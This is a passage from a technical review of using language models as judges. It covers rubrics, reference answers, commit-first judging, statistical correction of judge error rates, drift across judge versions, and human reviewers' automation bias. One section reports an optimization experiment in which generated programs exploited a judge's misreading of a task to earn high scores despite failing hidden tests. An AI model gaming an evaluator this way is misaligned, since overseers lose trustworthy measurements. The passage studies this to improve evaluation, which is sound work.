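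*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) came closer to such a test with BIGGEN-Bench, a benchmark for which people wrote separate criteria for each task. The researchers removed the criteria, the reference answer or both from the judge's prompt, then measured how well the average of five judge scores correlated with human scores.

| In the prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
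|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Criteria helped considerably here, more than reference answers did. Their benefits also overlap. For GPT-4o, adding criteria raised the correlation by 0.15 without a reference answer, but by half as much with one. Criteria are probably the better choice for a team that only has enough expert time to write one of them.

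Rubric length mattered less. When Yamauchi and colleagues described only scores 1 and 5, the judges agreed with people as well as they did with all five descriptions. This fits the earlier finding that descriptions of middle levels add little. Leaving them out also means the writer doesn't have to invent distinctions between adjacent levels, such as "mostly" and "largely".

Criteria did not make the judges much more consistent on this benchmark. Krippendorff's alpha across GPT-4o's five runs was 0.908 with criteria and reference answers, 0.909 without criteria and 0.896 with neither. On a second benchmark, built from answers designed to exploit judges' biases, removing the criteria lowered alpha from 0.865 to 0.839. A task-specific rubric therefore seems to reduce errors that persist across runs more than it reduces inconsistency between runs.

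Examples are another way to add detail. Huynh and colleagues gave judges three graded essays, with high, medium and low scores, and more context about the assignment. On a set of argumentative essays, this raised GPT-4o's agreement with human graders on all five criteria. For word choice, Kendall's tau rose from 0.452 to 0.554. The same additions left Llama 3.1 70B's agreement unchanged on two of those criteria and lowered it slightly on the other three, although they raised it a little on some other essays.

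The match between the examples and the task also seems to matter. On a test of instruction-following, where the examples came from different tasks, the additions changed tau by only 0.007 for GPT-4o and −0.019 for Llama, both 2024 models. It is safest to test a rubric change on the judge and material it is meant for.

### Rubrics written by models

Writing criteria for every question takes a lot of expert time, so developers often have a model write them. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) used GER-Eval to test how well this works. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, wrote a rubric for each of four datasets and then scored candidates with it.

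The models' rubrics looked sensible. They had five or six criteria on average when the model saw only a description of the task. Depending on the model, 67% to 92% of the distinct criteria corresponded to one in the human rubric. This overlap is limited evidence of quality, because a term such as "coherence" can refer to different things in two rubrics. Each model applied its own criteria fairly consistently, but agreement between models was lower.

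When the judges used rubrics written by people, their agreement with human scores depended on the subject. Siro and colleagues report correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9 on two sets of chat responses, about 0.5 on news summaries, and less than 0.3 on summaries of biomedical papers. Bad criteria from a model cannot explain the poor biomedical results, since people wrote the rubrics. The judges probably lacked the knowledge to tell whether a summary met the criteria, and a rubric from the same model would not supply that knowledge.

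Model-written criteria are therefore a reasonable first draft where the model has good knowledge of the subject. An expert should still review them, particularly for missing requirements, because nothing prompts a judge to check for a requirement that is absent from both the rubric and its own reasoning.

### When the reference answer is incomplete or ignored

A reference answer gives the judge knowledge it may lack and can expose plausible but made-up content. However, gaps in the reference can cause grading errors. If a question has two correct answers and the reference lists only one, a judge that follows the reference will reject the other.

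*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) tested reference-based judging on 624 short factual answers. This method wrongly accepted 5 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. The study also examined 26 answers that were labelled wrong based on the references but that human annotators found correct. LLM judges that saw only the references gave these answers an average score of about 0.3 out of 1, compared with 0.65 to 0.78 from judges that saw relevant facts from a search. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but answers that don't match are worth checking further.

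The judge may also disregard the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones, and paired them with candidate answers that matched either the original or the replacement. The judges were supposed to grade by the reference they were given, but they relied on what they had learned in training, which made their grading much less reliable. Common changes to the prompt did not solve the problem.

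When a reference answer contradicts what the judge model learned in training, the reference is often right and the model's knowledge out of date, for instance after a change in the law. A judge that ignores the reference because it seems false will then mark the correct answer wrong, so the reference fails in exactly the cases where it is needed.

If there is no reference answer, the judge can write one. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed why this might help in *Do Before You Judge*. They had eleven models judge whether answers to questions in 21 tasks were correct. Every model called too many answers correct, exceeding the true share by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. A model's ability to answer a question was also only weakly related to how well it judged other models' answers to that question.

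Lin and colleagues then gave each judge its own answer as the reference. The correlation between answering well and judging well rose by 0.35 on average. Developers can therefore choose a judge more easily, by picking the model that answers the questions best. The judge's verdicts also depend more on whether its own answer is right.

### Solving the task before seeing the candidate

Commit-first judging makes the judge's own answer binding:

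1. The judge sees the task without the candidate and writes its own answer in a form that allows comparison.
2. The system fixes that answer, so the judge cannot revise it later.
3. The judge or a program compares the candidate with the fixed answer and accepts it only if the two match.

It matters whether a judge commits to its own answer before assessing the candidate's. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, cites an experiment by C. Zhou in which judges who worked through the problem step by step with the candidate's answer in view accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When they had to commit to an answer first, they accepted 1.2%. Gozel also examined the default judge prompts in eight popular evaluation packages. Of the 24 prompts for tasks where commit-first judging makes sense, none used it, and nine used the step-by-step method that had failed in Zhou's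 experiment.

Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, and so has a commercial interest in showing that common judges fail. Others can recompute the results from the published test suites and run records, but the prompts and the search code are not public.

Gozel's own experiment tested whether a detailed rubric stays reliable when a system is optimized to score well. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote small Python programs in twelve rounds of eight programs each, and the two highest-scoring programs from each round were used as examples for the next. Half the score came from tests visible during the search. The other half came from Claude Opus 4.8, which judged the programs using explicit evaluation steps and an explicit rubric, as the DeepEval package's documentation recommends. Hidden tests checked whether each program was actually correct.

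The table shows how many of the 96 programs in each run failed the hidden tests but still scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Gozel ran each condition twice.

| Task | Explicit rubric | Commit-first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

The first task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. The winning program also merged the intervals from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, which do neither. The judge found the responsible line and described correctly what it did, but gave it as a reason for full marks because the judge counted neighboring whole numbers as touching. The rubric could not correct this error because the judge had misinterpreted a word in the task itself. The visible tests could not reveal it because the correct and faulty programs gave the same results on all of them.

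The search kept whichever programs scored best, so once an error that raised the judge's score had appeared, later rounds copied it. The figures therefore do not mean that a judge with a good rubric normally accepts more than 90% of wrong programs. The result is most relevant to training and to automatic searches for better prompts, which select in the same way.

Commit-first judging removed the problem on the interval task because the judge's recorded solution was correct. On the duration task, the judge's solution accepted badly formed text it should have rejected, and programs with the same fault scored well because they matched it. In one of the two runs, the final programs passed 66.7% of the hidden checks, the same share as the judge's solution, but their average score was 0.99.

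Gozel proposes having the judge solve the tasks several times beforehand and testing its solutions, a precaution that takes little work. Opus solved the interval task in one of three attempts, while the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it in all three. Haiku also judged that task better, and with the ordinary rubric only 4 of the 96 programs failed the hidden tests but still got a score of at least 0.8 from it. Neither model ever solved the duration task, where commit-first judging backfired.

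The precaution seems sound, but it predicted the outcome less well than Gozel suggests. A judge that solves the interval task only one time in three could easily have committed to a wrong solution, and the result might then have looked like the one for durations. Asking for several solutions and going ahead only when they agree would reduce that risk, except when the judge makes the same mistake every time.

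The experiment used only four small tasks and one family of judges. On two of the tasks, the programs were correct from the start, so no method could improve them. Gozel had set a rule in advance that would have excluded all four tasks, but the paper treats that rule as a design error. The results show that commit-first judging can fail badly, but they don't establish how often it does.

The method also requires a task where the judge can commit to an answer before reading the response. For the parcel reply, the judge could first work out from the shop's records that the parcel is due on Thursday and that the customer has 14 days to claim a refund, then compare the reply with those facts. A polite reply can take many forms, so the shop still needs a described scale to score courtesy.

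## Calibrating a judge on human labels and watching it over time

A judge with a precise rubric and a correct reference answer still makes mistakes. The shop can't have people read every reply, but it can have them grade a sample. It can then measure how often the judge is wrong on that sample and correct the judge's overall results. If the shop keeps the graded sample for later checks, that sample is called an anchor set.

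### Measuring the judge

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample from the replies that the judge grades in practice.
2. Have people grade the sample without seeing the judge's verdicts.
3. Run the judge on the same replies and count its errors of each kind.
4. Use these error rates to correct the judge's overall results.
5. Repeat the check on a schedule, and whenever the judge, the prompt or the kind of candidate changes.

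People grade before seeing the judge's verdict because reviewers who have seen it tend to accept it. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* points out that two people may still read the same rubric differently or overlook different details, and that a long answer is hard to sum up in one score. It suggests that experts decide which pieces of information an answer should contain and leave the judge to look for them. This is easier for the experts, but someone still has to check a sample of the judge's matches. The team should also settle its rubric before labeling the anchor set, because criteria tend to drift during grading.

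The sample has to resemble the decisions the judge will make. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, recommends a separate check for each criterion, since a judge that recognizes a complete answer may still misjudge whether a treatment is safe. Close comparisons also need their own check. Xu, Gaur and colleagues found in *The Progress Illusion* that judges correlated weakly with people when the compared models performed similarly. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), recent judges generally agreed with specialists about the best tool but not about the order of the others. The average Kendall's tau with the specialists' ratings was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5.

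A team that adjusts the judge's prompt until its verdicts match the human labels on a sample needs a fresh labeled sample to measure the judge's error rates, because the new prompt may fit peculiarities of the first sample.

### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose the judge decides only whether each of the shop's replies is acceptable. Its sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of acceptable replies that it passes, and its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of faulty replies that it fails. If the true share of acceptable replies is $\theta$, the judge will pass a share

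$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

The first term covers acceptable replies that the judge rightly passes, and the second covers faulty ones that slip through. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

If the judge passes 80% of replies, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, the corrected rate is 0.50 / 0.65, or 77%. Out of 1,000 replies, that means 769 are acceptable and 231 are faulty. The judge passes 731 of the acceptable ones and 69 of the faulty ones, for a total of 800, which matches the 80% pass rate.

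Epidemiologists have long used this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. The correction is only three points here because the judge's wrong passes and wrong failures largely cancel. If half the replies were acceptable, the same judge would pass 62.5% of all replies. If more than about 86% were acceptable, its pass rate would be too low instead of too high. A real improvement of 10 points raises the judge's pass rate by only 6.5 points.

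The formula corrects the total but not the individual verdicts, so the shop still doesn't know which 69 of the 800 passed replies are faulty.

### How wide the interval becomes

The shop knows its judge's error rates only from a sample, and this adds uncertainty. If the judge grades $n$ replies and people label $m_1$ acceptable and $m_0$ faulty ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

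$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

The three terms in the numerator come from the limited number of judged replies, the uncertainty in specificity and the uncertainty in sensitivity. When the judge is weak, the denominator is small, which magnifies all three.

With 1,000 judged replies, the 95% interval around the judge's uncorrected 80% pass rate is ±2.5 percentage points. That interval describes the judge's pass rate, not the true one. If people label a random 200 replies, about 154 will be acceptable and 46 faulty, and the interval around the corrected pass rate of 77% is ±7.3 points. Judging a million more replies would only narrow it to ±6.2 points, because the estimate of the judge's specificity would still depend on those 46 faulty replies.

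In Lee and colleagues' simulations, the interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value, while the corrected interval did so about 95% of the time. They also tried the correction with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, using human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. The corrected intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

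The shop could also ignore the judge and report that people accepted 77% of the 200 labelled replies, with an interval of 5.8 points either side. That is narrower than the corrected judge's 7.3. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge is worth using. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85%. Even at 90%, the corrected judge does better than the labels alone only when the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons are easier.

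### Prediction-powered inference

The error-rate formula wastes information, because it uses the labels to learn about the judge but ignores how many of the labelled replies were acceptable. Prediction-powered inference starts from that number and uses the judge to adjust it:

$$\hat\theta = \bar y + \lambda\,(p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{lab}})$$

Here $\bar y$ is the share of labelled replies that people accepted, $p_{\text{lab}}$ is the share of the same replies that the judge passed, and $p_{\text{new}}$ is the share of unlabelled replies that it passed. Suppose people accepted 77% of the labelled replies, and the judge passed 82% of those and 80% of the unlabelled ones. The labelled sample was probably a little better than average, so the estimate should be lower than 77%. With $\lambda$ = 1, it drops by the full two points to 75%.

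The weight $\lambda$ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's. If they don't follow them at all, the weight is zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. The table compares the three methods using the invented error rates from the shop example, with 1,000 unlabelled replies for the judge to grade and the best choice of $\lambda$. It gives each 95% interval as the number of percentage points either side of the estimate.

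| Human labels | Labels alone | Error-rate formula | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.7 | 13.0 | 8.7 |
| 200 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| 500 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 3.1 |

Prediction-powered inference is more precise, but it needs a labelled sample with the same mix of good and bad replies as the rest. Suppose the shop filled half its sample with faulty replies. People would then accept 50% of the sample and the judge would pass 62.5%. With $\lambda$ = 1 and a pass rate of 80% on the other replies, the estimate would be 67.5%, almost ten points too low. The error-rate formula would still give 77%, because it uses separate error rates for acceptable and faulty replies. Lee and colleagues found the same difference in a simulation in which only the share of correct answers changed between the two sets.

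### How many labels a judge can save

In the table, 200 labels with the judge's help are worth roughly as much as 330 without it. There is a limit to this saving, which Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, derived for pass-or-fail verdicts. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, then even an unlimited number of judge verdicts can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

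$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

They then proved that if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the graded model's answers, $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half and the factor is at most two. If a model answers 85% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are right 80% of the time, 200 human labels plus any number of judge verdicts are worth no more than 400 human labels. No other unbiased method of combining the labels and verdicts can do better, as long as people label a random sample and the method treats the judge as a black box.

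The factor-of-two limit is relevant to evaluating new models because they are often better than the available judges. The limit is higher when judging is easier than answering, such as when the judge has a reliable reference answer. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could multiply the value of the human labels by up to four. In practice, judges usually saved fewer labels than the limit allows. On the knowledge test MMLU, judges from 2024 exceeded a factor of two only when strong ones graded the much weaker Llama-2-7B, and they often fell well below it. With GPT-4 as the judge, the factor stayed below two for every model on MT-Bench. A judge that gave probabilities instead of plain verdicts did somewhat better, but still did not exceed two for the best models.

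A judge with a high agreement rate still needs to be checked against labels. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement can overstate one model's score by up to 10 points and understate another's by up to 10. Without further assumptions, its ranking of two models is certain only if they are more than 20 points apart.

They also describe a case in which the ranking is completely reversed. A judge grades yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and every model is right wherever the judge is right. The models then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, so each additional correct answer lowers a model's score by a point, and the best model ranks last.

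### Comparing two models

Measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them avoids the expense of labelling a separate sample for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this approach with answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

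| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Error-rate formula, shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Error-rate formula, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the correction with shared error rates turned a small lead for Gemma into a 33-point deficit, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, with a Youden's *J* (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The error-rate formula divides by *J*, so if *J* is 0.2, a five-point mismatch becomes a 25-point error.

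Estimating error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference identified the right winner but exaggerated its lead, with an interval that started at +5.9 points. With a judge this weak, a better judge or more human labels would help more than a better formula. Using the same error rates for both models also gave a confident wrong answer in mathematics, where the judge's *J* did not differ clearly between them.

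Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and *J* with intervals for each model, and making a weaker claim when *J* is low or differs between models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimation, and an extension lets those rates vary between groups of outputs.

The choice between the two corrections depends on what is likely to change. If the shop tracks one model from week to week, the share of faulty replies may change while the type of fault stays similar, so the shop can reuse the judge's error rates for a while. If it compares two models, it should label replies from both and use prediction-powered inference.

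### Correcting scores with anchor essays

The simplest correction for numerical scores is to add the judge's average shortfall from human marks to every score. Sunkavalli's essay audit, which compared twelve judges with human marks, measured the shortfall on some ENEM essays and tested the correction on 400 others. The table gives the typical error on the 0–1,000 scale, averaged over the judges.

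| Correction | Anchor essays | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Same amount added to every score | 10 | 167 |
| Same amount added to every score | 30 | 162 |
| Same amount added to every score | 100 | 160 |
| Scores shifted and stretched along a straight line | 100 | 154 |
| Whole distribution of scores matched to the human one | 100 | 178 |

Thirty anchor essays gave about four-fifths of the best improvement, and using 100 added little. Matching the whole distribution worked less well than a simple shift because it fitted chance features of the anchor essays. No correction came close to removing the error, because none identifies which essays a particular judge overrates or underrates.

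The effect was clearest at a pass mark. With Nova Lite as the judge and a pass mark of 600 points, 56% of all essays passed on the human marks but failed on the judge's. A correction based on 100 anchor essays reduced these wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified. Some of that may come from errors in the human marks. On one set of English essays, where a trained rater provided the standard, the uncorrected judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays, while a second trained rater wrongly failed 4%.

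Sunkavalli planned these tests after the main study, so they are weaker evidence than the study's registered results. They still support the conclusion that none of these judges should decide alone who passes.

A correction also applies only to the rubric the shop or school used to measure it. When the judges gave the same ENEM essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, their severity changed by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the judge.

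### New versions of the same judge

The correction also stops being valid when the judge changes. The audit compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays, and severity differed between the older and newer model in every pair.

| Change of judge | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
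| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The direction of the score change varied even within the Sonnet family, so the effect of one update doesn't predict the effect of the next. If a school moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two terms, its pupils' marks would fall by 133 points even though their writing had not changed. With 100 anchor essays for each version, the false decline disappeared on average, and the remaining error was within 13 points in 95% of simulated cases.

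All five changes involved a new model name, which a careful user would notice, so the results provide little evidence about how often a judge changes under the same name. Some providers can switch the model behind a name without warning. The audit ran every judge through one cloud platform, so a shift could also come from the platform's software. To detect such changes, Sunkavalli had each judge periodically score the same 12 essays at temperature zero. This check showed that the provider had withdrawn Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

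The school can detect most shifts with a small anchor set. It has the old and new versions score the same essays and tests whether the average difference is larger than chance would produce. With 20 essays, this test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of four of the five shifts, and it raised a false alarm about 5% of the time. It was too weak to reliably detect the smallest shift, which was 19 points between the Opus versions. The difference between two versions' scores had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points across essays, so the average over 20 essays has a standard error of roughly 10 to 23 points. About 100 essays were enough to detect the 19-point shift.

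Monitoring agreement with human scores is less efficient. Sunkavalli expected updates to change severity without changing agreement, but agreement also changed in four of the five pairs. With 20 essays, a monitor based on agreement had a 77% chance of detecting even the 133-point shift, and it could not show whether the new version was harsher or more lenient.

Scoring old anchor essays again needs no new human work, but it detects only changes in the judge. If the shop starts selling furniture and customers begin asking about assembly, the judge may make mistakes that the anchor set can't reveal, so people also have to label some new replies regularly.

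### When the experts disagree

All these methods treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that experts agree or have a procedure for settling their differences. Medical studies show that results can depend heavily on this assumption. In Li and colleagues' review, one judge scored 83% when it had to match at least one expert but 51% when it had to match the majority. The first standard is lenient because, when experts disagree on a yes-or-no question, either answer matches at least one of them.

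For *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists labelled 50 cases from a benchmark on cancer treatment. One agreed with the benchmark's label in all 50 cases and the other in 34. Of the 16 disagreements, 15 concerned whether the case contained enough information or whether the treatment could be better. The paper suggests that one oncologist may have applied the study's definitions strictly while the other followed preferred clinical practice. The benchmark's designers could decide which of these standards they want, but averaging the two oncologists' labels would hide that choice.

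Expert disagreement doesn't account for all of a judge's errors. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), experts agreed with one another on 75% of comparisons in dietetics and 72% in mental health, but with the judge on only 64% and 60%. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians agreed only moderately on whether answers showed appropriate uncertainty (kappa 0.47), but all four judges erred mainly toward leniency. GPT-5.5 was too lenient 16 times and too strict once, and even the most balanced judge, Grok, was too lenient 10 times and too strict 4 times. The study covered only 50 items, but random disagreement between clinicians would not make every judge err in the same direction.

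The alternative annotator test measures a judge against the disagreement among experts. It leaves out one expert at a time and compares how well the judge and that expert agree with the rest. A judge that does at least as well as most of the experts can stand in for one, and the test can allow it to do slightly worse because it is cheaper. This standard is fair when a single expert would otherwise have done the grading, but if the experts hardly agree with one another, it is easy to meet and passing it means little.

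Another option is to report the result separately for each expert. Measured against one of the shop's graders, the judge has the sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.70 used above, and the corrected pass rate is 77%. A second grader might accept vaguer refund terms, which could change the figures to 0.92 and 0.80 and the corrected rate to 83%. The six-point difference comes from the shop's own standards, so a better judge would not remove it.

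### Screening judges without human labels

Expert time is scarce, so some researchers try to discard bad judges before any expert grades a reply. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, did this for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Their procedure has six stages:

1. Decide what to measure, and leave anything that code can check to code.
2. Look for missing, impossible or constant scores.
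3. Test whether judges that run on local computers agree with two commercial judges about as well as those two agree with each other.
4. Test whether a judge favors its own model family or the source of the training data.
5. Check whether the choice between the coaching models depends on the judge or on how the researchers handled the data.
6. Compare the surviving judges with experts, who grade independently.

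They tried the first five stages on five judges and 200 scenarios. Two local judges, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, passed the third stage on six of seven measures. The procedure also exposed faults that average scores would have hidden. Some of one coaching model's replies had been cut off, and one commercial judge reported hallucinations that no other judge found.

The third stage is the weakest. A judge passes if the test detects no difference from the commercial pair, so a small or noisy sample makes it easier to pass. The commercial judges may also share a mistake, and a local judge that makes the same mistake will appear accurate. DeShong and colleagues say that their screening doesn't validate a judge, and they have not yet carried out the sixth stage.

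This kind of screening can't be used to estimate a judge's sensitivity or specificity, which the correction formulas require. The shop could still save work by using it to narrow ten possible judges down to two, then having people label the 200 replies needed to measure those two.

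## People reviewing individual verdicts

The shop can use calibration to estimate how many of the judge's verdicts are wrong, but not which ones. To find and fix those, a person has to confirm or change individual verdicts, or decide cases in the judge's place. This works if the reviewer is more accurate than the judge on those cases, forms an opinion independently of it, and sees the cases it got wrong.

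### Whether the reviewer knows better

In specialist fields, experts often judge answers better than LLMs do. The physicians whose ratings served as the reference standard in Ajmal and colleagues' study agreed closely with one another (an intraclass correlation of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the LLM judges often approved answers the physicians had rejected.

Experts and judges can also disagree completely about which work is good. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews above those by AI systems. The judge, a Qwen model, gave the human drafts an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness, compared with 2,490 for GPT-5.2. Elo ratings are calculated from pairwise comparisons, and a gap that large means the judge almost never preferred the human draft. The judge agreed more with the experts on whether a review covered the expected papers, with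 a correlation of 0.55 between their scores. Expert time is therefore better spent assessing the quality of the argument than checking the reference list.

Human reviewers sometimes miss errors that language models catch. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors reviewed code that contained planted bugs. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example, yet they caught far fewer of the bugs than the language models of the time. The contractors wrote shorter reviews than the models did, and some did not know the libraries involved.

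Even specialists miss errors that a model can find. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic checker on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in all of them. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after the corrections. In another paper, the checker found a mistake that people and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. A team should therefore test its reviewers on cases with known answers, just as it tests the judge.

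### Who answers first

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, call one form of it the rubber-stamp effect. People who check a judge's labels come to trust them, grow tired, and approve labels they should question. The results then look like human evaluation but mostly repeat the judge's verdicts. Dietz and colleagues base this on earlier experiments and ran none of their own.

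In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested whether it matters if people see an AI's assessment before or after making their own judgment. They gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases with witness statements. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right about two cases, but in the third it contradicted the witnesses. One group first gave their own judgment (high, medium or low), then saw the AI's assessment and confirmed or changed their answer. The other group saw the AI's assessment first, then gave their judgment. The table shows the results for the case the AI got wrong.

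| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in their own judgment | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong assessment | 13.5% | 19.7% |

People who judged before seeing the AI's answer were much more accurate, but they lost most of that advantage once they saw it. The remaining gap, 43.2% against 34.2%, was not statistically significant. Few people in either group accepted the wrong answer. Most of those who failed to correct it chose "medium", so the AI's mistake seems to have made them unsure rather than convinced them. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites this experiment as evidence of blind agreement, which overstates the result.

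A second experiment, with 260 people and nine clearer cases, showed a similar pattern. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged first put the average probability of guilt at 18 out of 100, compared with 28 for those who had already seen the AI's assessment. But when confirming or changing the AI's assessments, only about 30% of each group corrected all three wrong ones. Seeing a correct assessment first had improved accuracy in the first experiment but made no significant difference in the second.

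Asking reviewers for their own judgment first therefore loses much of its benefit if they can change it after seeing the LLM judge's verdict. Agudo and colleagues recommend that the person decide, the machine give a second opinion, and a third party settle disagreements, but they did not test this arrangement. Their participants were laypeople working with an invented system, so trained graders may be harder to sway. However, officials may defer more at work than volunteers do in an experiment. According to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite, Catalan officials who use an algorithm to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending disagree with it only 3.2% of the time.

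### Labels that drift toward the model

Labelling text is closer to reviewing an LLM judge's verdicts. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) hired 410 crowdworkers to mark which themes appeared in excerpts from community conversations. The main test used 200 excerpts about health and vaccination, with 20 possible labels and five people per excerpt. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's suggested labels as plain text, as text marked as coming from an AI, or already highlighted on the form.

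| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Suggested labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

Workers took longer with the suggestions, partly because they also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without, so they were not just clicking through. They also felt more confident with the suggestions. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 excerpts to 19 when people saw the suggestions as text, which would change what a health department concluded about the community.

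This is a particular problem when people's labels are used to measure a judge. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who worked unaided, but 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The task was subjective and the unaided workers often disagreed, so some of the suggestions people accepted may have been improvements. But the higher score isn't evidence of that, because GPT-4 had influenced the labels it was scored against. The labels in an anchor set must therefore come from people who have not seen the judge's verdicts. Checking that reviewers agree doesn't rule out this influence, because agreement rises when they all see the same suggestion.

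Some teams feed reviewers' corrections back to the judge as examples. If the judge's verdicts influenced those corrections, the examples will reinforce some of its mistakes.

Reviewers don't necessarily stop the worst errors. In *Putting a human in the loop*, people supervised an algorithm that estimated others' performance as a percentile. They adjusted 60% of the estimates that were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors. When they did adjust an estimate, they moved it 9.6 points if the error was large and 11.3 points if it was smaller.

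### Testing whether reviewers are paying attention

Dietz and colleagues suggest two ways to detect rubber-stamping. One is to have people label some candidates without help and compare the results with labels that people only checked. The other is to plant mistakes, such as flipped verdicts, and count how many the reviewers catch.

If the shop flips 20 correct verdicts among those it sends for review and the reviewers restore 12, their estimated detection rate is 60%. With only 20 planted errors, though, the true rate could easily be 40% or 80%. Flipped verdicts may also be easier to notice than the judge's own mistakes, which usually come with a plausible rationale. The test is therefore better at detecting careless reviewing than at confirming careful reviewing.

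In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI assistant made people more accurate at checking facts in AI output, but they relied on it too much when it showed its label, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. For the parcel reply, the reviewer's screen should therefore show the relevant line of the refund policy and hide the judge's score until the reviewer has decided. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings reduced how much people took on an AI's bias, though the participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task.

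Replacing the person with another AI reviewer doesn't remove the problem. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a false claim from an earlier screening could change a judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence itself. Making the judge less responsive to such claims also removed some useful corrections, so telling a judge to ignore all earlier findings has a drawback.

### People working with an AI critic

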